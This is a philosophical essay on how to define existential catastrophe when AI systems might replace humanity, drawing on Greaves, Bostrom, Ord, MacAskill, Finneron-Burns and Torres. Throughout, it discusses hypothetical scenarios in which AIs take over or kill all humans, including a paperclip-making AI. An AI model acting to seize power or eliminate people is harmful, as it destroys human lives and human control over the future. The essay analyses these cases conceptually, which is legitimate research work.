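If we use evidence to define an existential catastrophe, measuring an event by how much news of it should lower our expectations, we can end up counting the discovery of a loss as a catastrophe. Suppose a few thousand people live on in a reserve, believing that happy machines run the rest of the world, and then discover that the machines feel nothing. Their estimate of the future's value collapses, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe. Surely it isn't one, because it caused none of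 the loss, which occurred when the machines took over.

Greaves makes the point with a dictatorship whose subjects eventually learn that they can never overthrow it. She proposes asking what the discovery would cause and ignoring what it would reveal. We hold fixed the probability that the regime is permanent and consider only how the future would differ if people came to believe it was. This way of revising probabilities is called counterfactual imaging. It comes from decision theory, where philosophers use it for choices that are a sign of good fortune without causing it. On this approach, the discovery causes little loss of value, and the takeover remains the catastrophe.

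Events that everyone knows about raise the opposite difficulty. If a permanent dictatorship had taken power in 2010, our expectations in 2023 would already include it, so it couldn't lower them further. One answer Greaves offers is to judge the event by the evidence people had before it happened. Any human or machine looking back on the replacement of humans by AI would have to do the same.

### Who dies in the benchmark?

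So far the example has assumed that human extinction would leave nothing of value. That is reasonable if AI systems still need people to run power stations and repair machines. But if the AIs could manage without us, they would carry on even if every human died painlessly tonight, and their future would have the same 60% chance of being worth 100.

If "humanity" in the formula means human beings, *V*<sub>X</sub> is now 60. The loss from human extinction is then only 40, and the threshold is half of that, or 20. The loss from replacement is still 40, which is now well above the threshold, so replacement counts as an existential catastrophe.

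| Chance that the AI future is worth 100 | Cost of replacement | Threshold if extinction leaves nothing | Threshold if extinction leaves the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 50: not a catastrophe | 0.5: catastrophe |
| 60% | 40 | 50: not a catastrophe | 20: catastrophe |
| 30% | 70 | 50: catastrophe | 35: catastrophe |

In the last column, killing all humans and leaving the AIs in charge counts as an existential catastrophe unless the AIs' future is at least as good as ours on average, in which case nothing is lost. This is because the benchmark is the loss from that same event, so the event causes 100% of the benchmark loss, which is more than any α below 1. The definition seemed to be about value, but how we read one word in the benchmark is enough to make it almost species-specific.

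The verdict would also change over time for no good reason. While AIs depend on people, the benchmark is an empty world, and a replacement that loses 40 units of value is acceptable. Once the AIs can look after themselves, the benchmark rises to 60, and the same loss becomes an existential catastrophe.

Greaves avoids most of this because her conclusion defines "humanity" as short for "Earth-originating intelligent sentient life". If the AIs are conscious, they count as part of humanity, so they die in the benchmark along with everyone else. *V*<sub>X</sub> goes back to 0, and a 60% chance of a good AI future is again enough to keep replacement below the threshold.

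The definition therefore still names a bearer, but as the group that dies in the comparison rather than the group that must survive. Greaves needs this because the benchmark should leave out any value that would exist with or without humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never contact. On the narrow reading of "humanity", the AIs' future isn't part of what we stand to lose either, because it too would go ahead without us.

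Even the broad reading leaves a gap. Suppose the footnote's unfeeling but benevolent AI already exists and, if left to itself, has an 80% chance of creating a population whose lives are worth 100. It isn't sentient, so it doesn't count as part of humanity and survives the benchmark extinction. *V*<sub>X</sub> is then 80 and the threshold is half of the remaining 20, or 10. Replacement by this AI loses 20 in expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it leaves a better expected future than the conscious AIs whose takeover did not count. We could close the gap by stipulating that the benchmark removes everything from Earth that might ever create value, whether or not it can feel, but that would also be a decision about who or what the definition is about.

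A related problem arises in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a report by William MacAskill and Philip Trammell for the research organisation Forethought. They measure value by the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe, and give the extinction of all life from Earth a value of 0. A future very close to 0 counts as an existential catastrophe. If space would otherwise stay empty, a worthless AI that spreads through it scores about 0, so it correctly counts as a catastrophe. But if aliens would have made good use of that space, an AI that crowds them out scores far *below* 0. The definition then doesn't count this outcome as an existential catastrophe, because its value isn't close to 0.

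MacAskill and Trammell didn't want to reclassify AI takeover in this way, so for cases involving aliens they propose a different baseline, a takeover by AIs that spread, feel nothing and pursue some worthless goal like making paperclips. This gives a sensible result, but they had already decided how to treat the takeover and chose the baseline to fit that decision.

### Whose values?

A definition based on lost value can also depend on who survives because of what "value" means. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that it refers "simply to whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and some people care about the survival of human beings for its own sake. One of them might be certain that the AIs replacing us will be conscious and happy, and still think that their future is worth only 40 if ours is worth 100, because no humans are in it. She would count the replacement as a loss of 60 and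 an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares only about how much happiness there is would count no loss, even if the two of them used the same formula and baseline and agreed about all the facts.

A definition based on lost value can cover uploads, posthumans, and unfeeling machines that look after happy animals, without our first having to decide which of them count as humanity's heirs. It also gives sensible answers when people survive without power, because it depends only on how well the future is likely to go. But we can't say whether an existential catastrophe has happened until we have decided what is valuable and how likely the AIs are to achieve it.

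In March 2025, participants in *Discussion Thread*, an online debate on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, voted on whether to give priority to preventing "our" extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life. One voter noticed that, under this definition, an AI could kill all biological humans without causing extinction, as long as the AI itself continued to exist, and decided to ignore the footnote.

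The organiser considered counting a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival, and a world run by an AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction. Another participant in *Discussion Thread* objected to "baking judgements about what's morally valuable into the question". This might be all right for people who think moral questions have objective answers, but others could disagree forever about whether extinction had occurred. The participant also asked what we should say if one small component of a mostly worthless AI had a little moral value. A definition based on the *amount* of value can answer that question, since a little value makes only a little difference, but it can't do much about the disagreement over what is morally valuable.

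### Potential

Bostrom and Ord write of lost potential, not lost expected value. Greaves argues that the difference disappears once we say what "potential" means.

Under the most obvious definition of potential, the value of the best future that remains possible, almost nothing destroys potential, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back where it was. More realistically, a dictatorship that leaves a slight chance of escape destroys no potential by this measure, because the best possible future is still as good as it was before.

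The same is true of replacement by AI. If the successors' future has even a 1% chance of being worth 100, the best remaining future is still worth 100. Replacement would then count as an existential catastrophe only if the AIs were certain to fail. The claim that humanity's potential "remains intact" under AI successors could therefore mean that a good outcome is likely, or merely that one is possible.

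Potential could instead mean how well things would go, on average, if humanity did the best it could. Ord considers something like this in a note to *The Precipice*. Greaves rejects it because it assumes people will act well, and many worrying scenarios are bad precisely because we don't expect them to. For example, we can't assess a permanent dictatorship by assuming everyone will follow the best possible policy.

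The remaining option is to weight each future by its probability, which brings back expected value. Greaves concludes that using the term "expected value" in the definition would be less confusing. She also treats Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent, and takes Ord's "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer phrase. This reading leaves out Ord's emphasis on moral agency, but the omission does little harm if the catastrophe is defined by value, because an inability to respond to moral reasons would then matter only if it made the future worse.

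### Definitions without value judgements

We could try to avoid disagreement about value by using a purely descriptive definition. It would contain no evaluative words, so people could check whether it applied without doing ethics. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to Greaves in correspondence that such a definition might have advantages. Scientists often avoid value judgements in their work, and people with different values could at least agree on what had happened.

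Greaves isn't persuaded, because scientists can study a scenario, such as an AI that makes a regime permanent, without deciding whether to call it an existential catastrophe. People with different values will also disagree under either kind of definition. With a descriptive one, they agree that a catastrophe has occurred but argue about how bad it is, as Bostrom's pessimist and utilitarian do over a lifeless planet, while with an evaluative one, they agree that any existential catastrophe is terrible but argue about which events qualify. She thinks neither disagreement is clearly more useful.

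Greaves does see a use for adding some descriptive conditions, such as permanence. Suppose a sadist creates more people this century than we expect to live after 2200, and all of them live in constant torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as in human extinction. But none of the disasters that people actually worry about is like this, so she includes "permanent" in her preferred definition of existential catastrophe: "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

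*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) takes a more descriptive approach, treating existential catastrophe as a family of three outcomes. Extinction is the disappearance of all living humans. Irreversible collapse is the permanent loss of enough of civilisation's capacities, and disempowerment is the permanent loss of meaningful influence and of any means of regaining it. The distinctions are partly meant to stop people from unknowingly treating evidence that AI could do serious harm as evidence that it could end humanity.

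These categories are much easier to apply to AI succession than expected value is. If a conscious, flourishing AI civilisation replaces us, we can classify the outcome just by knowing that all living humans have disappeared. But this is easy because the category specifies whose disappearance counts. A descriptive definition can avoid value judgements only by naming who must survive, and asking why that should be living humans leads back to questions about value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* itself explains existential risk from AI in terms of "humanity's future potential", and keeps the term "AI extinction risk" for biological humans.

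### Losses below the threshold

In the example, replacement by AIs with a 60% chance of success is not an existential catastrophe, but it loses 40% of the future's expected value. Any definition with a threshold excludes losses that fall below it, and recent writers have pointed out how large those losses can be.

MacAskill and Trammell set the threshold very low. They define the best feasible future as one better than 99.99% of the outcomes we think possible. On a scale where that future is worth 100%, they call a future an existential catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They use a band rather than exactly zero because most people would want to include a takeover by AIs with the wrong goals, which is "very unlikely to have literally 0 value". By this standard, an AI civilisation that achieved 1% of that best future's value would count as survival.

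The formula can give a different answer. MacAskill and Trammell offer illustrative figures: an 80% chance that we avoid existential catastrophe this century, and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we do. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best. AI successors certain to achieve 1% of the best would reduce that expected value by 87.5%, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. Successors certain to achieve 5% would reduce it by only 37.5%, which is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold, even though they would fall 95% short of the best feasible future. Mediocre successors may not look like much of a loss because we probably won't do very well ourselves.

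MacAskill and Trammell use the same figures to argue that the quality of the future deserves more attention. On these figures, there is a 20% risk that we don't survive, and if we do, the future still falls 90 percentage points short of the best possible. Removing a hundredth of that shortfall would do 36 times as much good as removing a hundredth of the risk. They are less sure how easily anyone could improve the future's quality, and say that if their argument fails, it probably fails there.

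In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi make a related case against Bostrom's maxipok rule. They agree with Bostrom that a catastrophe need not involve extinction, but question whether only drastic losses should matter.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world in which terrorists could build weapons that kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian rule would permanently reduce the future's value by 5%. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe counts. MacAskill and Assadi split any policy's effect into the change in risk, here a gain of 1, and the change in how good the future is if we survive, here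 a loss of 5.

Maxipok would do no harm if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi think this unlikely. Different groups might divide space and use their shares well or badly, so the total value could fall anywhere in between. A human dictator or an AI that held power permanently could also create a society of almost any quality, depending on their goals. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long term should work on any issue where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including the rights of digital beings.

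A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarises the argument, found a weaker version of Bostrom's picture more plausible. Perhaps *most* of the events that could permanently make the future worse would leave less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had. Those events would then be existential catastrophes even with α at 90%, and maxipok would usually be good advice.

AI succession could be an exception. An AI civilisation might do much that we would value but lack something important, such as humour or love between parents and children. If that made its future 40% less good than ours, the loss would be too small to meet either of Greaves's thresholds. But it would be four hundred times the smallest loss that deserves our attention by the standard MacAskill and Assadi propose.

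## Why must the surviving life originate on Earth?

The surviving life must come from Earth so that a civilisation elsewhere in the universe does not count as making up for the loss of ours. Greaves, who explains the requirement most fully, treats "Earth-originating" as a way of picking out the future that begins with us, and does not think the planet itself matters. The term usually works well enough, but it fails if another intelligent species evolves here long after our extinction, because that species would also come from Earth yet might never know we had existed.

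### The value lost and the share lost

Greaves allows survivors to live anywhere because physical location has "no intrinsic moral importance". If it doesn't matter where people live, it is hard to see why it should matter where their ancestors evolved. She keeps the Earth-origin condition because she wants to measure how much value we would lose, not what share of the universe's value that would be.

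Suppose our future is worth 100, and aliens in a distant galaxy have a future worth 900 whatever happens here. Our extinction would destroy 100 whether or not the aliens existed, though it sounds less drastic as 10% of the universe's value than as all of it. Similarly, a fire that kills a family is no less terrible in a large city than in a village.

This argument gives us a reason to ignore aliens who would exist anyway, but not a reason to require that the surviving life originate on Earth. Some scientists have suggested that life began on Mars and reached Earth inside meteorites. If they are right, we are arguably not Earth-originating life, yet our extinction would be no less of a catastrophe. Or suppose that human settlers on Mars build a conscious AI out of Martian minerals. Greaves would presumably want to count it as one of ours because humans built it, even though they built it on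 Mars.

### A second intelligent species

Suppose a virus kills every human and every other ape, and thirty million years later the descendants of raccoons have language, cities and telescopes. Has humanity died out?

In his 2009 paper *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom writes, "If humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct." He adds in a footnote that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth to take humanity's place, but that its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future.

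In 2013 he defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. The raccoon people are intelligent life from Earth, so by that definition they are part of humanity. Yet the same paper describes a species like theirs as replacing an extinct humanity, and it counts our premature extinction as an existential catastrophe even if such a species appears. These claims conflict, so either the raccoon people are part of humanity and humanity was only absent for a while, or "humanity" means something narrower than Earth-originating intelligent life.

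Bostrom could narrow "humanity" to mean the intelligent life that exists on Earth today, its descendants, and anything they build. This would exclude the raccoon people, who are only our distant cousins, but include machines, which matches what Bostrom says about machines elsewhere. In a shorter text with the same title and year, *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he writes that humanity's remoter future "might be dominated by artificial minds", and calls them our "mind children", a phrase he takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. So he includes machines in humanity's future but excludes a new species of mammal, which makes sense if connection to us is what matters.

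A descent condition has to distinguish making something from merely causing it. The raccoons may have flourished because we were gone, but helping to cause their civilisation by dying can't be enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose instead that the last scientists, knowing they would soon die, had altered the genes of some raccoons in the hope that somebody would come after us. Ord counts new moral agents that we "give rise to", and these scientists seem to have given rise to the raccoon people, even though it took thirty million years.

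If Greaves required the surviving life to be descended from us, she would have to give up her view that an evolved competitor might replace us without any catastrophe. Even if such a species lived alongside us, learned our languages and gradually took over our universities, it would not be descended from us, so the requirement would exclude it along with the raccoon people.

Continuity might be a better test. In the longer 2009 paper, Bostrom distinguishes between the human species going extinct by turning into something else and by dying out "without any meaningful replacement or continuation". A gap between us and our successors doesn't seem to matter much by itself, although the most obvious reading of continuity would rule one out. If the virus killed everyone and, a thousand years later, an automatic system thawed some frozen embryos and raised the children, it would still be odd to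 say that humanity had lost its future.

Perhaps what matters is whether something of ours carries on. In another note, Bostrom says that the end of *Homo sapiens* may not be an existential disaster if by then we have developed new intelligent life that continues and expands on "what we valued in old biological humanity". But a species could inherit what we valued without descending from us. If the raccoon people found a library sealed in a dry mine, deciphered it, took up our mathematics and learned to play Bach, they would inherit a good deal from us. European scholars recovered much of Greek science after a gap of centuries, though other people had kept it alive in the meantime.

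Bostrom could also keep his definition of "humanity" and change what counts as extinction. His 2013 definition covers "premature" extinction and uses the word "permanent" only in the clause about potential. He might therefore say that intelligent life goes extinct whenever it disappears before technological maturity, even if it later returns. The virus would then have caused an existential catastrophe, as he wants, and the raccoon people could still belong to humanity.

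This reading gives a strange result in two similar cases. In one, some farmers survive a nuclear war and their descendants take thirty million years to rebuild industry. In the other, nobody survives the war, and the raccoon people build industry after the same delay. Both civilisations turn out equally well. Little is lost by the delay in either case, since it is well under 1% of the five billion years that Bostrom takes as the average life of a star. But only the second war would count as an existential catastrophe, because it left a gap in intelligent life.

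Requiring the surviving life to descend from us is the repair that comes closest to Bostrom's verdicts, because it gives up the idea that all intelligent life from Earth counts. Anyone who adopts it must also explain why our descendants should matter more than equally happy strangers.

### How likely is a second chance?

This discussion matters only if a second intelligent species is likely to evolve. Bostrom thought in 2013 that this was far from certain, and less likely if whatever killed us also killed the great apes. The time available is also limited, because as the Sun grows brighter, rocks weather faster and draw carbon dioxide out of the air. Eventually plants will no longer be able to photosynthesise, and large animals will run short of food and oxygen. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) adopts an estimate that this is about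 900 million years away.

Kipping treats the origin of life and the later appearance of intelligence as chance events, each with a steady but unknown rate, and asks which rates best fit when each occurred on Earth. Life appeared in the first fifth of Earth's habitable period, and a technological civilisation only in the last fifth. From this he infers 3-to-2 odds that intelligence would be rare if Earth's history were rerun.

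Those odds are close to even, and they are for a planet that starts with no life. If a virus killed only the apes, most of the evolution needed for intelligent life would already have happened. According to the timeline in Bostrom's 2009 paper, cells with nuclei took 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler ones, and the first multicellular organisms took another 1.4 billion. Evolution would not have to repeat either step, but it would have to repeat the step to intelligence, which Greaves includes among the past events that may have been very unlikely in advance.

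The answer therefore depends on how long today's animals would typically take to produce another civilisation. Mammals took 66 million years after the dinosaurs died out to produce ours. If the average wait were twice that, and the chance were the same every year, another intelligent species would be 99.9% likely to appear before the deadline. If the average were four billion years, roughly how long life on Earth took to produce us, the chance would be 20%. If it were a hundred billion years, the chance would be less than 1%.

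Our own history is poor evidence for choosing between these figures. Only a species that did evolve intelligence can ask how long it took, so we would find that ours evolved fairly quickly even if intelligence almost never evolves that fast. Kipping discusses a similar problem with life's early start. If intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, life had to begin early for us to be here, so the early start doesn't by itself show that life begins easily.

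Even if a new intelligent species were certain to evolve, it might not last. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, compared the chance that humans will avoid extinction with the chance that a new intelligent species would both evolve and avoid its own. Suppose humans have a 30% chance of lasting, and that if we don't, another species has a 60% chance of evolving and then a 40% chance of lasting. The new species' overall chance is 24%, which is lower than ours. It could be higher only if the new species were better at surviving than we are.

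Tonn's comparison leaves out that if we fail and enough time remains, the other species still has its 24% chance. While humans exist, the chance that some civilisation from Earth lasts is therefore 30% plus 24% of the remaining 70%, or about 47%. If all humans died now, it would be 24%. So if the other species counted as humanity, killing every human being would roughly halve humanity's chance of lasting rather than reduce it to zero.

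### Aliens who would use the same resources

Greaves's argument covers aliens whose future goes ahead whether or not we survive. But some aliens might benefit from our absence. If they settled a thousand galaxies that we would otherwise have settled, their gain would partly make up for our loss.

Michael Aird, who proposed "descendants" as a substitute for Bostrom's phrase, saw that the possibility of aliens complicates any definition. He considered defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the long-term potential for value in the whole universe, which would avoid singling out a planet or species. But suppose our future would have a value of 100, and aliens would achieve 80 with the same resources if we were gone. Our extinction would then reduce the universe's potential value by only 20, and it might not be an existential catastrophe. If no aliens could reach those resources,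 the same extinction would reduce it by 100 and would be an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, we would have to survey distant galaxies to know whether our extinction counted.

If we keep the requirement that the loss be humanity's, our extinction counts as an existential catastrophe in both cases, but we can no longer assume that an existential catastrophe is very bad. If the aliens would do as well as we would have done, our extinction makes the universe no worse in the long run, though billions of people have still died. If they would do better, it is a gain. Our extinction could also be worse than we supposed, because aliens who used the resources to torment one another might produce a future worth −50 instead of 100, a loss of 150.

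Aird accepted this second set of consequences. He doubted that aliens should make much difference in practice, since we don't know whether they exist or whether they would do good or harm. Bostrom would not have to change his mind either, because he had already allowed in 2013 that an existential catastrophe might turn out to be relatively benign.

This case is more awkward for a definition that uses human extinction as its benchmark. Greaves leaves out only the value that would exist with or without us. The aliens' future depends on our absence, so it belongs in her calculation. If our future would be worth 100 and theirs 80, the loss from our extinction is 20, and a threshold of half that loss is 10. A permanent government that made our future 15% worse, while keeping the aliens out, would then be an existential catastrophe. Without the aliens, it would have to destroy more than half of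 our future's value to count as one. It seems wrong that the existence of decent aliens nearby should turn a moderate loss into an existential catastrophe.

Substitutes also make the cause of our extinction more important. If a virus killed us, the raccoons or the aliens could still take our place. An AI that killed us and then filled reachable space with worthless machinery would prevent either from doing so. If we expected substitutes to achieve 30 on average, the loss would be 70 from the virus and 100 from the AI, although each had killed the same number of people. This doesn't apply to every AI disaster, since an AI might kill everyone and then break down, or never leave the solar system.

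### What an AI inherits

An AI that people build on Earth satisfies both the origin condition and a descent condition that counts the things we make as descendants. It also leaves no gap in intelligent life, because it is already running when the last human dies. Inheritance is the only one of these conditions that it might easily fail.

| Who comes after us | From Earth? | Descended from us or made by us? | No gap? | Carries on what we valued? |
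|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon people who never learn of us | Yes | No | No | Only by coincidence |
| Raccoon people who study our library | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Children from frozen embryos | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on their upbringing |
| An AI that takes up our projects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI that kills us and starts afresh | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by coincidence |
| Aliens who arrive after we are gone | No | No | No | Only by coincidence |

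The last column depends on the meaning of "what we valued" in Bostrom's note. It could mean general goods such as love, knowledge and enjoyment. An AI that erased our archives and then invented its own music and kinds of friendship might have all of these, but so might the aliens, who got nothing from us. On that reading, inheriting what we valued just means having a good future, and we are again judging the AI's civilisation by its quality.

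It could instead mean particular things, such as our languages, our stories and our unfinished research, which an AI could only get from us. On this reading, the conscious takeover, in which an AI kills everyone and then builds a happy civilisation, would be an existential catastrophe if the new beings discarded all of these things, and might not be one if they kept them. Whether they kept them seems minor compared with the murder of eight billion people.

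Knowing our culture would not be enough on either reading. A future AI could know our literature better than any scholar and care about none of it, just as a historian can know a religion thoroughly without believing it. But we can't ask a successor to keep everything. A twelfth-century monk would find that most Europeans today have abandoned much of what mattered most to him, and we don't usually conclude that his civilisation left no heirs.

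## What is the case for defining the catastrophe as the end of human beings?

In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that there can be no humanity without human bodies. She would therefore say that humanity had gone extinct if an AI killed everyone but carried on our science and music. She spends much of the paper, however, arguing that human bodies are not enough for humanity to exist.

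### Humans without humanity

The simplest definition of humanity is all living human beings. On that definition, humanity dies out when its last member dies, as the dodo did. Finneron-Burns offers three cases in which people survive but humanity arguably doesn't.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can just about feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. Someone who only adds up happiness would think this slightly better than an empty world, provided the couple's lives were worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point was, and doubts that anyone who worries about existential risk would be comforted to hear that "a few happy people survived". She also thinks it is unclear how many people make up humanity, just as it is unclear how many trees make a forest.

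She uses the forest to answer Frick, who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake. He says that valuing something in this way need not mean wanting more of it. We can cherish the Great Sphinx, for example, without wanting a second one. But people, unlike the Sphinx, die, so humanity lasts only if new people are born, just as a forest lasts only if new trees are planted. If we cherished every living person and nobody had another child, we would have respected each human being and lost the species, a result that Frick told Finneron-Burns he does not intend.

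The Stupid Virus infects people and takes away their ability to reason. Finneron-Burns adds that we might reach the same state by depending on technology until we lost our intelligence. She argues that people who value humanity mainly for its science, art and moral progress should think losing our intelligence is no better than extinction, because all three would stop.

In the Hell on Earth scenario, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Frick says we have reason to ensure "not that humanity grimly soldiers on" but that it flourishes. Finneron-Burns points out that this could mean two things. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, so that humanity ends when flourishing ends. Or it might be what makes humanity worth preserving, in which case humanity continues but loses its value.

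She builds flourishing into her definition, but it seems more natural to say that humanity can survive without flourishing. Suppose nobody flourishes under the world government, but it falls after forty years and the next generation lives well. By her definition, humanity went extinct and then came back. It is simpler to say that humanity had forty terrible years. She could avoid this result by requiring the misery to be permanent, just as Bostrom and Ord require the loss of potential to be permanent.

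Bostrom and Ord can agree that all three cases are existential catastrophes if nobody ever recovers. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's remark that a future in which a small population "ekes out a miserable existence" would be an existential catastrophe. The three cases are a problem only for the plain sense of human extinction, by which a species is safe while any of its members are alive.

### Why bodies?

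The three cases suggest that humanity consists of what people can do and enjoy, such as reasoning, making art and living well. If so, humanity could continue without any people. Finneron-Burns imagines that we have all uploaded our minds into machines, or that conscious AI systems have replaced us. The machines make discoveries, feel emotions and never catch diseases, and they may have much more time than we do for "robot games and leisure".

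She expects many readers to object that they want human beings to have these things. She has some sympathy for this objection, but says that anyone who makes it must explain why human bodies matter, apart from what people do with them. Writing bodies into the definition of "humanity" doesn't remove the need for an explanation.

Her own explanation borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it may matter *to us* that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. She therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". By this definition, humanity goes extinct in all three of her cases, and also when machines replace us, however well they live.

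Finneron-Burns concludes that the continuation of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction, but her definition doesn't support a claim that strong. Suppose a virus is about to kill everyone, and the last engineers can either leave an empty planet or switch on conscious machines that will live happily for a million years. By her definition, humanity goes extinct either way, but that doesn't mean the engineers have no reason to switch the machines on. People who love their own families most usually still care whether strangers live or die. Perhaps she means only that the machines would not save *humanity*. That follows from her definition, but it leaves open whether their existence would be good.

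Torres gives a separate reason to doubt that humanity would survive being uploaded. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres argues that an uploaded mind would not be you, even if it were conscious. A computer could run two copies of the upload. If both were you and one stopped, you would be alive and dead at the same time. Torres cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who regards pressing the "upload" button as an expensive form of suicide.

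If that is right, then if everyone uploads, everyone dies and leaves a copy behind. It sounds strange to say that this is not a catastrophe. But the argument is about whether each person survives, and humanity has always outlived its individual members. A defender of Bostrom's definition could agree that billions of people had made a fatal mistake by uploading and still maintain that humanity survived.

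### A definition or only a preference?

Kinship is a good reason to want human beings to survive, but it is less clearly a reason to define "humanity" in a particular way. Parents care more about their own children than about other people's, yet they don't define a famine by whether their own children starve.

One could reply that people use the concept of existential catastrophe to decide what to prevent, so it would be of little use if it left out something most of them cared about deeply. This has some force, but a definition based on lost value already lets people who care about human survival count its end as a loss. It also makes clear that they and those who see no loss disagree about what counts as a loss. If people instead build their preference into the definition of "humanity", the two sides may seem to disagree about who survived, even though both know that the machines did and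 the people did not.

The appeal to what matters to us also resembles less attractive appeals, such as a nationalist might make in saying that great discoveries matter only if his countrymen make them. The preference for humans is easier to defend because, as far as we know, it excludes nobody alive today. But the definition would start to matter if we shared the world with conscious machines, and that defence would then be weaker.

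Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the most important reasons for prolonging our species are partial, meaning they come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects these eventually to favour hastening the end of the species, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two.

If these reasons depend on people's attachments, they can change when the attachments do. Suppose that the last few generations come to love the machines they have built and stop wanting children. Humanity still goes extinct by Finneron-Burns's definition when the last of these people dies. But she included bodies because it matters to us that humans are the ones who think and create, and by then that would no longer matter to anyone alive. One could reply that it matters to us now, and we sometimes think our wishes should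 count after we die, though we don't usually let them overrule the wishes of everyone who comes later.

Ordinary language may be a better argument for requiring bodies, since hardly anyone would call a building full of computers humanity. It supports Finneron-Burns's view when machines replace us, but counts against it in the three cases where people live on. Most people would say that the couple in Last Man Standing were human survivors, and that the victims in Hell on Earth were a large part of humanity, or all of it.

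What makes a body human also matters. Under a strict species definition, even benign evolution counts as a disaster, as Torres complained in 2015. In a footnote, Finneron-Burns considers the possibility that we evolve into another species of the genus *Homo*, probably with greater abilities. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk wouldn't see this as humanity's extinction, or as particularly bad, and takes this as further evidence that people don't care about preserving the species itself.

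Her definition could allow for the new species if "human" covered the whole genus. She mentions that scientists use the word this way, but restricts it to *Homo sapiens* because the other species in the genus died out long ago. The wider meaning would solve the problem of gradual evolution, but Bostrom's question would arise again, since a genus seems no more likely than a species to mark the limits of what we have reason to value.

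We could instead draw the line by kinship, but different people would draw it in different places. A comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* points out that on the standard Christian account, people remain fundamentally human after the resurrection, even with new "glorified bodies". Someone who believes this already accepts that a human being can survive a very large bodily change.

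### Three kinds of extinction

Torres separates the question of who belongs to humanity from what it takes for humanity to go extinct. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) applies a framework developed in *On the Extinction of Humanity*, a paper for the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Under the minimal definition, humanity has gone extinct if it once had members and later has none. This definition is simple, but nobody can apply it without knowing who counts as a member.

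In the narrow sense, "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*, while in the broad sense it also includes certain successors. Besides Bostrom's definition, Torres quotes one from Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to cover our descendants too, even non-biological ones, if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Moral status is roughly how much a being matters morally for its own sake. This test differs from Bostrom's test of intelligence and Ord's test of moral agency. A conscious machine that could suffer but couldn't follow a moral argument might count as human under Greaves and MacAskill's definition.

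Suppose a superintelligent AI counts as our descendant, has the required moral status, and kills every member of our species. Humanity, in the broad sense, has survived. Torres says the event would be "more like genocide than omnicide" (the murder of everyone). But genocide is already one of the worst crimes, so humanity's survival in the broad sense would do little to excuse the killing.

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, a 2023 *Salon* article, Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction occurs if our species disappears for ever. Final extinction occurs if our species disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. As an example of normative extinction, Torres describes a world whose inhabitants do experiments, write poems and cheer for their favourite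 teams just as we do, but experience nothing.

| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Normative extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone and nothing takes our place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flourishing posthumans gradually replace us | Yes | No | Only if successors ought to be human |
| Conscious, flourishing AIs replace us | Yes | No | Only if successors ought to be human |
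| AIs that feel nothing replace us | Yes | No | Yes, if successors ought to be conscious |
| An AI kills us and makes paperclips for ever | Yes | No | Yes, on almost any view |

Oddly, we avoid final extinction in the paperclip case because the AI that kills us outlives us. Torres calls this "a technological case of parricide".

Normative extinction depends on a standard that whoever uses the term has to choose. Finneron-Burns could choose having a human body, and every terminal extinction that left successors would then also be a normative one. Bostrom and Ord would choose a different standard. Using these terms, all three could at least describe a future in the same way before arguing about it. If conscious AIs replaced humans, they could agree that this was a terminal extinction but not a final one, and disagree only about what the AIs ought to be like.

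### Do warnings of extinction mislead the public?

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many others signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Torres replied that the extinction some notable signatories most wanted to avoid "isn't what most people have in mind". Most people understand human extinction as the end of our species. According to Torres, many people behind such warnings care only about final and normative extinction, and would be glad to see *Homo sapiens* disappear if the right successors took over.

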